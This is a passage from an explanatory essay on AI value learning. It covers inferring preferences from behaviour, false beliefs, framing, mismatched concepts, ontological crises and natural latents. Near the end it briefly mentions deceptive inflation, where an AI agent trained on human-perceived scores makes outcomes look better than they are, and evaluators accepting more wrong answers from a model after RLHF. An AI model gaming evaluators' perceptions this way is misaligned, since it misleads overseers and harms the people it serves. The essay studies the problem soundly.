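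"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function R, which covers what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

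In the rescaling problem, the analysts at least agreed that the tenant prefers a quiet flat A to a noisy one. Here they can't be sure even of that, because she may hate quiet and always pick the flat with the lowest perceived value. More data can't rule this out, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. An AI system can't avoid this risk by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does on her behalf, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

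Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if we prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data. The explanation with the perverse tenant may seem absurdly complicated, but this preference doesn't help us rule it out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

For any sensible pair of planner and reward function, a short extra instruction in the program that describes them can put a minus sign in front of both. The person then wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way, so her behaviour stays the same. The program is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

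Some useless explanations may even be simpler than the sensible one. Anyone who has a program for the sensible explanation can run it to get the person's behaviour, then add a line saying that she wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that her only goal at each moment is to do what she does. These explanations need to contain little more than the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. For instance, it has to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

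The argument about minus signs is solid, as long as the programming language can express simple operations briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for working out what people want from how they behave, despite a very long search.

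### Assumptions or interpretations?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which wants are likely. The practical response is to find a small set of such assumptions and build them into the model.

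Armstrong goes further in the essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he denies that having certain preferences is a fact about a person. He compares attributing preferences to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something, such as a chess program, as a rational agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's stance is instead meant to find out what would satisfy the person. He thinks taking it feels like plain observation because evolution has given everyone much the same capacity for empathy. In his view, an AI system without that capacity could predict us perfectly and conclude that we are fully rational, and it would not be wrong.

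A commenter called Veedrac objects that this confuses a model with the thing it describes. We can map temperatures to numbers so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and both maps are about equally simple, but some things are still hotter than others. People likewise have feelings of liking and disliking, whatever function an observer uses to represent them. Armstrong replies that an outside observer would still have no reason to describe us as having one set of preferences rather than another, and that it is enough for us to have preferences from our own point of view.

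Veedrac's objection limits what the theorem can prove about people. The theorem concerns behaviour, and two planners that produce the same behaviour could work very differently inside. A brain scan, or the feeling of dread on a noisy night, might show which planner the tenant has. But an observer would still need an assumption to infer what she wants from the scan, and most analysts have only people's choices to work with. For them, it makes little difference whether the missing assumption describes a fact or expresses an interpretation.

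### What a detour reveals

Programs that infer beliefs and wants together usually rely on Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, wants | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, wants) × P(beliefs, wants).

The middle term is a theory of how people act, and the last is the *prior*, the probabilities the observer starts with. If two explanations make the actions equally likely, the odds between them come entirely from the prior. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that 5% of shoppers like Ben want anchovies, while 9% want tuna and will mistake this can for it. When Ben takes the can, the observer should be about 64% sure that it was a mistake. De Font-Reaulx notes that knowing Ben hates anchovies would also be evidence of a mistake.

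In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason like this about each other. In their animations, a hungry student leaves his office to find a food truck. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most, although no Mexican truck appeared, and that he had expected to find one behind the building.

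The walk around the building alone would not have told them this much. Leave the Lebanese truck aside, and let p be his probability that the Mexican truck is there. Checking is worth the effort if

p × (value of Mexican food − value of Korean food) > cost of the detour.

He would walk around the building if he slightly preferred another truck to the Korean one and was confident it was there, or if he strongly preferred it and had only a faint hope of finding it. Viewers learn more when he returns to the Korean truck, because they know what he just saw and turned down.

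Sixteen people watched a large set of these animations and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with a model in which the student notices everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and tends to choose the best plan, given a small penalty for each step. They also tested three simpler models. The table shows how each model's output correlated with people's ratings across 73 scenarios.

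| Model | Wants | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from his movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that leaves out false beliefs unsurprisingly fails to predict people's ratings of beliefs. More importantly, it also does worse on wants, because it can't explain a trip to a truck that isn't there. The movement cues match the full model on beliefs, but only after Baker and colleagues fit ten weights to people's answers, and the cues did worst on wants.

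In a second experiment, viewers could not see three food carts and had to work out their locations from the student's search. The full model's correlation with the viewers' answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model in which the student always knows the true state.

These correlations measure agreement with human viewers, not accuracy, because the student is a moving triangle and there is no fact about what he wanted. The experiments support Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that people share assumptions about each other, and help to identify those assumptions. Here, beliefs can be separated from wants by assuming that the student sees what is in view and searches efficiently, and by using a prior that treats the possible beliefs and wants as about equally likely. Baker and colleagues had to drop five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's behaviour made no sense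 under the assumption about how he sees and searches.

### False beliefs and temptation

It is harder to infer what people believe and want when they don't act efficiently. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Only some people foresee that their preference will reverse as the dates get closer.

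In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person on her way to a vegetarian café takes a long route that avoids a doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation. But the route also passes a closed noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model assigns probabilities to all the explanations it can represent, and noodles have a high value only in those where she believed the shop was open. When the researchers asked people to explain the route in their own words, most answers fitted categories in the model, and the three most common categories were also the model's top three.

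Another person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program attributed the doughnuts to temptation and gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed, but this is weak support because the margin of error was seven points and the judges may have been evenly split. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and rises if the program starts with a lower probability that people choose at random. Evans and colleagues use that prior and a fixed list of the ways a person can go wrong to choose between explanations of her behavior. The program will interpret an error that isn't on the list as unusual tastes or random choice.

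### Wrong ideas about how things work

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such mistakes by watching people do tasks whose goals are already known. Their program searches for physical laws under which the person's actions would be nearly optimal. With only one task, it can find a silly answer, such as laws under which every action leads straight to the goal. Having people pursue several goals rules this out, because the same laws must explain all their actions.

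Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags at one of nine sites. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program found that the players' actions fitted a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues used this version to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer carry out the action that would get the craft there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

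The players may not have believed that the game was slow. Somebody who understands gravity perfectly but can't react fast enough would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified picture because the true one is too demanding. The difference between believing something and acting as if it were true hardly matters for helping someone land a spacecraft, but it matters more if the aim is to find out what she believes.

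Knowing her goals in some tasks, and assuming that her beliefs stay the same across tasks, makes it possible to separate her beliefs from her wants. The program first learns her beliefs from the tasks with known goals, then uses them to infer what she wants in the others. In a simulation, a method that tried to learn both at once beat random guessing but did much worse than this two-step method. Reddy and colleagues say that unknown goals usually make it too difficult to learn the right beliefs.

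*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) tries to separate what people believe from what they want, using their ratings of a robot. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for cleaning the whole house except a living room with a hardwood floor. A program that assumes she understands the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from her rating about what she wants.

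In the model, the owner plans what the robot should do based on what she wants and what she believes about the robot. Her rating depends on the probability her plan gives to each action the robot took. If the robot took two actions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 of the maximum. The program then searches for wants and beliefs that fit her ratings.

To test it, Gong and Zhang simulated people who misunderstood the robot's controls, such as by thinking that "up" meant "down". Suppose such a person wants the robot to go to the top of a grid. She will praise it for choosing "down", just like someone who understands the controls and wants it at the bottom. Their ratings look much the same in the middle of the grid, and differ clearly only in response to how the robot behaves near the edges. Gong and Zhang found that methods which ignored mistaken beliefs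 could infer the exact opposite of what people wanted. Their own method recovered people's wants better, both in simulation and in a user study. When different combinations of wants and beliefs fit the ratings equally well, it relies on the rating formula and on priors over wants and beliefs to choose between them. If people rate robots in some other way, the method may attribute the difference to their wants or to their beliefs.

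### People who are still finding out

The methods so far look for one set of beliefs about how things work. But somebody who has just signed up to a film service may not know yet which films she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the choices of a person who is still learning what is good for her. The observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

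Suppose first that he can assume only that she learns to choose well, so that her average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. He can then find out what she likes best by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But he may never learn anything else about her preferences. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike all other films or enjoy every kind equally, and watching her choose more thrillers will not tell him which.

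The observer can learn much more if she keeps making mistakes that follow the logistic rule, or its extension to more than two options, so that she often picks something nearly as good as her favourite and seldom something much worse. If her estimates also approach the truth fast enough, her early mistakes matter less as the record grows, and he can eventually recover all her preferences from how often she chooses each option, as developers do with comparisons.

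Here, a model can distinguish her beliefs from her wants by the pattern of her mistakes and the way her estimates converge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the logistic rule describes limited human minds poorly, since following it exactly would require perfect estimates of every option's value. Convergence is also a strong assumption outside films, since people who keep steering Elfie away from the edges may never correct their beliefs about the ground.

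### Asking people what they expect

In 2004 the economist Charles Manski argued that economists should measure people's expectations directly, by asking them in surveys what probabilities they give to the events that matter for their decisions. Choices are often compatible with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and economists had usually settled on one by assuming that people's expectations were correct. If the tenant says that flat A has an 80% chance of being quiet, and her answer is accurate, that rules out the second analyst's explanation. Shaheen and colleagues used a rough version of this method when they asked people to rate Elfie's risk of slipping on a scale from 1 to 5.

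Known probabilities are especially useful when they are neither very high nor very low. If the tenant is certain that flat A is quiet, or certain that it is noisy, she will make the same choice whether flat B is worth 4 or 9 to her, so an analyst can't tell which it is. But if she switches from one flat to the other when her probability of quiet passes 0.625, flat B must be worth 7. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in which people trade off two types of mistake. An observer can identify the trade-off more easily when the decisions are more uncertain and, with enough uncertainty, can do so even if people don't decide optimally.

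People may answer surveys carelessly, or give the probability they would like to be true. Economists often try to prevent this by paying for accuracy, but a payment that depends on what happens is another bet, which brings back the problem of state-dependent utility. Suppose an economist offers the wife a standard payment scheme, under which people with state-independent utility earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs. Money is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers, so her best answer is 90%, even though she believes his chance is 10%. Without payment she has no such reason to exaggerate, but she also has less reason to think hard about her answer.

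## What if the person's concepts do not match the model's description of the world?

An honest answer about probabilities helps an analyst only if he asked about the features the person uses to compare her options. Suppose the tenant is choosing between two flats with identical noise readings for every hour of the night. The noise comes from lorries in one flat and from a courtyard fountain in the other. She calls the flat with the fountain peaceful and prefers it. A model that describes flats only by their decibel readings has to give both the same utility, however accurately anyone predicts the readings. Her perception has supplied both the weights B(s|o) and the features by which she compares the flats, and the model has no term for those features.

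An *ontology* is the set of concepts in which a person or a model describes the world. Two ontologies may differ only slightly, as when a model includes a distinction that a person overlooks. But the person may care about something that a better model of the world doesn't contain.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The concepts a person uses can change with the wording of a question. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students how the United States should respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. With the sure programme 400 people would die, and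 with the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the sure programme.

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two groups had the same options. Both groups also read the same probabilities. A utility function over the number of deaths gives each programme the same value under either wording, so it can't explain both majorities.

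Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording. Readers tend to compare "saved" with 600 deaths and "die" with none. Suppose the strength of a reader's feeling grows with the square root of the number of lives. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the sure programme scores √200, or 14.1, and the gamble scores one third of √600, or 8.2, so she takes the sure programme. When they are described as deaths, the sure programme scores −√400, or −20, and the gamble scores two thirds of −√600, or −16.3, so she takes the gamble.

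Most decision theorists accept *description invariance*, the principle that a person should rank options the same way under any equivalent descriptions. People who break the principle often accept it too. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people reverse their choice between two equivalent versions of a problem even when they answer both within a few minutes. After rereading the problems, people still wanted the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted their answers to agree. If an analyst asks such a person for her real ranking, she may not have worked one out yet.

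Critics reply that readers may not take the descriptions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open, so a reader may take it to mean *at least* 200, and may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On those readings, the sure programme is better in the first version and worse in the second, so both majorities chose sensibly. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200", but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found that it persisted after that change in their own experiments.

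A speaker's choice of words can also be evidence. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns that the glass was probably full before. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that many framing effects work like this. The wording is then part of the observation o, and it changes the listener's beliefs as any other evidence would. This probably explains some framing effects, especially when a doctor or a salesperson chooses the words. It explains less when the same person has seen both wordings and still feels drawn toward both choices.

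### The door that Alice doesn't notice

The experimenters in a framing study write the descriptions, so they know how these differ. But people usually simplify a situation for themselves, and nobody else sees the result. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) examines what happens when an observer ignores this simplification. In its example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, reachable only through an unlocked building. Alice treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she sees the way through will conclude that she prefers fast food.

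Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified version of a task a *construal*. The true rules of movement are T, but Alice plans with simpler rules T̃, in which nobody can walk through a building. Standard methods assume she plans with T and infer only her reward function R from her path. Rane and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer R and T̃ together, much as the food-truck model infers wants and beliefs.

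One experiment used three grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had light-coloured notches that a person could walk through. A simulated person who prefers pink but treats every block as solid sees a route to the pink goal in only one grid, so she goes to yellow in the other two.

A rough calculation shows how the method can change the inferred preference. Suppose a person who thinks both goals are open goes to her favourite nine times out of ten. If she knows about notches, the probability that she goes once to pink and twice to yellow is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers pink, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers yellow. An observer who starts undecided and assumes she knows about notches would be 90% sure that she prefers yellow. But if she ignores notches, yellow seemed to be her only option on two of the trips, so those trips are not evidence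 of her preference. The probability of the same three trips is then 0.9 if she prefers pink and 0.1 if she prefers yellow. An observer who starts undecided about her preference and considers both construals equally likely would be about 83% sure that she prefers pink.

The simulations gave the same result. In this scenario, the standard program inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint program correctly inferred a preference for pink. Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% of them identified the preferred goal, compared with 70% in the difficult one. Their average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the standard program's, although each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

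The instructions helped the participants a good deal by explaining that notches are hard to see, that some people don't pay attention to them, and that everyone picks the preferred goal if it seems accessible. So the experiment shows that most people can allow for someone else's concepts once they know which concepts matter, but not that they would have thought of the notches on their own. Even with this help, 30% got the difficult case wrong.

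Rane and colleagues also give a formula for the most that an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The loss in return is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d,

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, R_max is the largest reward in size, and d measures the biggest difference between T and T̃ for any single move. If a person thinks that an open square is solid, d is 2, its highest possible value. With γ at 0.9 and R_max at 1, the formula allows a loss of 180. But returns can then only lie between −10 and 10, so no mistake can cost more than 20. The formula is informative for small mismatches, and the evidence that overlooking a notch does real harm comes from the simulations.

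Alice's concepts are at least easy to express in terms of the observer's, because her "block" is his block with one distinction missing. He also had only two construals to consider, whereas Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook.

### Wanting ghosts to be happy

The case is harder when the person's concept has no counterpart in the model. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*, a name he took from earlier posts by Abram Demski. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) begins with an AI system that tries to learn a person's values by asking her to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. Nothing in the pictures draws her attention to it, so she ranks that world the same as one without the genocide. If the system includes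 a news photograph of mass graves, she ranks that world low, and the system may learn that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

So far this is the same problem of missing information, with pictures instead of a log. The natural remedy is to tell the system to aim for what she values in the world instead of her estimate of it. Wentworth argues that this remedy may have no clear meaning. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the system should aim for.

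Wentworth thinks nearly everything people want involves things they infer from what they see and hear, such as friends, trees and other people's happiness. Happy ghosts are an extreme example. A statistical model represents such things as *latent variables*, which explain observations but are not directly observed. A person's utility function takes the latent variables of her own world model as inputs. But she wants the things themselves to be a certain way, and her model may be wrong about which things exist. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, her latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model, and to say what "correspond" means.

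An AI system designed to help her will therefore repeat her mistakes if it plans with her world model. It could plan with a better model, but that model may not contain the inputs her utility function needs. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid this problem, because an action may not fit into her model either. For example, someone from the Middle Ages could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

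Her choices are also an incomplete guide to what she values. Suppose her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each person's happiness. When a decision affects only her neighbour, she has to compare only the neighbour's term under each option. She never has to work out the whole sum, and a stranger whom none of her decisions affect never enters into them, even though she may care about that stranger.

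Wentworth thinks some concepts, unlike "ghost", match patterns in the world. Trees, for example, recur all over the world, and examining one tells you something about the others. An alien with a very different world model could notice the same pattern and use it to make predictions.

### Moving a goal into a new model

The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its goal is no longer well defined in its new model, a problem de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. Hibbard's agents, which compute utility on a learned world model,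 would be at risk of this whenever they improved the model.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on the old states. He looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over the old ones. The utility of a new state t is then

U₁(t) = Σ φ(s|t) × U(s), summed over the old states s.

To choose φ, De Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction and requires that each model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see. He quantifies the differences with a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions,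 and picks the two maps that make the total smallest.

De Blanc's example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program found the following map, rounded here.

| New cell | Matching old cell |
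|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the third of the original four cells. The same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell, in the middle, about 0.5, so the agent would walk to the fourth cell, next to the right end. But someone who wanted the third cell because it was two steps from the entrance on the left would choose the new third cell. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, and neither includes her reason for wanting the cell.

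De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the subject. It works only if the models have a finite number of states and the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and the calculation becomes unmanageable for large models. Even in the corridor example, the search reached several different solutions depending on where it started, and he reports the best of ten runs.

### Who decides what counts as a good translation?

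De Blanc's program always returns a map, even if the old concept matches nothing. Demski raises this worry about translation in general in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021). He would like a system to detect when no good translation exists instead of acting on the least bad one.

Demski separates the mismatch of ontologies from several problems often discussed with it. Solving any one of these would leave the others open. One is that nobody can evaluate a whole world, so somebody has to say what it would mean to evaluate it better. Another is how to direct a system towards human values without writing them all down. A third is how to tell people's wants from their beliefs by their behaviour, and a fourth is the danger that a system will change people's values to make them easier to satisfy.

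His main example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. He considers people who want to get rid of depression but can't understand this more detailed account, and an AI system that understands it but has no variable called "depression". The system shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is gone. It also shouldn't fall back on their cruder model, since it could help them more with its own.

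Demski suggests looking at this from the point of view of the people who want help. They can't check the system's model, but they can form beliefs about how well its judgements track what they care about. He wants the system to use models that track those things well by the people's own standards, meaning that they expect its estimates to match the truth, even when those estimates differ from their own. Suppose a woman thinks that she recognises depression correctly in 80% of cases and that the system does so in 95%, with independent errors. She should then expect only the system to be right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.2) and only herself to be right in 4% (0.05 × 0.8), so when they disagree, she should expect the system to be right about 83% of the time (0.19 / 0.23). If developers train the system to agree with her instead, it will learn her mistakes and be right in only 80% of cases.

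People already trust experts whose concepts they don't share. Someone may trust a good psychiatrist to judge her depression better than she can, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory of it. But such trust can be misplaced. The evaluators who accepted more wrong answers from a model after RLHF presumably thought those answers were correct.

If there are no ghosts, it seems that nobody has to worry about their happiness, so Demski makes the example harder by imagining a community in which the happiness of dead ancestors is the main reason people give for being honest, working hard and not killing relatives. On learning that there are no ghosts, members might keep all these values and drop the explanation. They might keep only what they never justified by ghosts, such as dancing and good food. Or they might go through their values one by one and ask which they would have held anyway. An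 AI system might correctly predict which they would do, but the members might not trust their own first reaction and might want help thinking it through.

One commenter on Demski's essay doubts that this happens often. Most of what a person values, such as protecting her family, doesn't depend on ghosts even if she says it does, so she would still value it after learning that ghosts don't exist. Another commenter makes a similar point about people who light incense for ghosts. Since there are no ghosts, something else must explain the habit, perhaps a wish to fit in or a liking for incense, and some of those explanations may be values worth serving. Both objections make a total collapse of someone's values look unlikely, but they leave open which explanation to act on, since the habit is consistent with several.

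A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that it treats a person as having one fixed world model. Because people learn, the reviewer would instead give a person many possible models and a utility function that applies to all of them. In this proposal, utility is defined on a loose basic description of the world, and every detailed model that the person might come to believe includes a map back to that description. She would then never face de Blanc's crisis, because the translation exists before she changes her mind. However, the basic description can't change, so it has to be loose enough to fit anything she might discover.

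### Concepts that different minds would share

All these proposals would be easier to carry out if people and AI systems already had mostly the same concepts, and there is some evidence that they do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible way of dividing up the world. Researchers have also found structures in neural networks that seem to represent familiar human concepts, and different networks often learn similar representations.

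Wentworth and Lorell ask when one mind can be *sure* that another has its concept in some form. Suppose Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the connection between the two parts with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once she knows Λ_A, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.
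- *Redundancy*: she could work out Λ_A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. You can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules' movements in one portion from their movements in a distant one.

If Alice's variable Λ_A meets both conditions, any variable Λ_B of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. Once Bob knows Λ_B, the two parts of the world are independent for him. But Λ_A can be calculated from either part, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Λ_B also fixes Λ_A.

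No condition weaker than redundancy would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. For his variable to determine hers in that case, she must be able to work hers out from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂, so she must be able to work it out from either one alone, which is what redundancy requires.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of their theorem that allow for error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The majority side is nearly always the same in both batches, unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely at the start, someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where one bit is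 the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

For the tenant, the amount of traffic outside a flat could be a natural latent. A recording from either the bedroom or the kitchen reveals it, and apart from the traffic, the sounds in the two rooms may be nearly independent. An analyst who explains the connection between the recordings must then have the tenant's concept of traffic in some form, although he may still have to find out which of his variables it is. This isn't guaranteed for "peaceful", because nobody can work out from a bedroom recording what the stairwell feels like. Depression probably fails both conditions. Poor sleep alone doesn't establish that somebody is depressed, and if poor sleep directly causes low mood, the two remain connected even among people who are equally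 depressed.

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two parts of the world it applies to, though they may disagree about other things. This is a serious restriction here, because people with mistaken perceptions are exactly those whose predictions differ from a better model's. The tenant thinks that 80% of flats that are silent at midday are quiet at night, while the letting agent thinks that 60% are, so the theorem does not apply to the concepts they use to connect midday with midnight.

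Redundancy is also demanding, and researchers have tried to relax it. On a cold morning your mirror may fog up and you may get goose pimples. The temperature explains both, and after seeing the mirror you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either. A concept like this is a *stochastic* natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) that whenever such a concept exists, there is also one that each observation very nearly determines. In this example, the second concept would be roughly whether the air is cold enough to fog the mirror. They later found a step in the proof that they couldn't repair, and published a new proof in August 2026.

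Other recent work is about whole systems of concepts. Eisenstat (2026), in *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, uses many latent variables and distinguishes them by which observations each one contributes to. This might suit a concept like "peaceful" better, since one shared variable could cover traffic and another the neighbours. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that an analyst can recover hidden concepts from data in several classes, without assuming what kind of concepts they are, if the classes are diverse enough. Someone who had only seen quiet flats with courtyards, for instance, would have trouble telling the value of quiet from the value of a courtyard.

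These theorems concern concepts that help explain or predict observations, but people also care about distinctions that predict almost nothing. A woman may treasure a ring because her grandmother wore it, and refuse to swap it for a copy that no jeweller could tell from the original. The rings do differ, since her grandmother wore only one of them, but no measurement of the rings would reveal this. If a model is trained only to predict such measurements, distinguishing the rings would not improve its predictions.

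## When can a model leave perception out?

A jeweller can forecast how many customers will trade in their old rings without understanding why some refuse. He can record which rings people traded in and which they kept, and assume that the next customers will behave much like the last. A letting agent could forecast tenants' choices in the same way, from the true noise level of each flat and the share of viewers who took it. Both would be using a *reduced-form model*, which links true world states directly to choices and leaves out what happens in between. Such a model can forecast choices well even when people perceive their options badly, but only while they keep perceiving them in the same way.

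### Averaging over what people see

A true state affects a choice only through what the person observes. If P(o|s) is the probability that state s produces observation o, the value that a reduced-form model gives to s is

V(s) = Σ P(o|s) × [Σ B(s′|o) × u(s′)],

where the outer sum runs over the observations o and the inner one over the possible states s′. The expression in square brackets is the perceived value after observation o, so V(s) is the average perceived value of the observations that s produces. The observation return that Lang and colleagues define is the same average, taken over courses of events instead of states.

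At midday, quiet and noisy flats are both silent, so tenants value both at 8.4. The agent can find this number from tenants' choices without knowing that they think a silent flat has a 0.8 probability of being quiet, or that a quiet flat is worth 10 to them and a noisy one 2. With flat B at 7 and β at 1, he predicts that 80% of tenants will take flat A whether it is quiet or noisy, which is correct as long as they view it at midday.

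Suppose the agency then moves all its viewings to the night.

| Flat A | Share the model predicts will take it | Share who take it after a night viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80% | 95% |
| Noisy | 80% | under 1% |

If four in five of these flats are quiet, the overall share falls only from 80% to 76%, so an agent who checks only the total may think his model still works. Tenants still want the same things, but noisy flats are no longer silent at viewings, and the old V averaged over what tenants used to observe. The agent has to collect new choices and start again. Someone who knew the tenants' utilities could have forecast both figures before the first night viewing.

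The model can also fail even if viewings stay at midday. If tenants read in the newspaper that only half of the flats silent at midday are quiet at night, the perceived value of silence drops to 6 and only about 27% of tenants will choose flat A over flat B.

A builder who uses V to decide which flats to build will do much worse than the agent. Suppose thick walls make a flat quiet but raise the rent by an amount worth 1 to each tenant. According to the model, a quiet flat is now worth 7.4 and a noisy one 8.4, so he builds thin walls, but the true values are 9 and 2. His forecasts may stay accurate for years, because 80% of tenants who view the noisy flats at midday will take them, as predicted, even though they would have been better off in flat B. Training an AI agent on such scores can have the same result, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

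Adding tenants' beliefs to the model would not be enough to save the builder. If he knows that they believe 0.8, their midday choices tell him only that

0.8 × u(quiet) + 0.2 × u(noisy) = 8.4.

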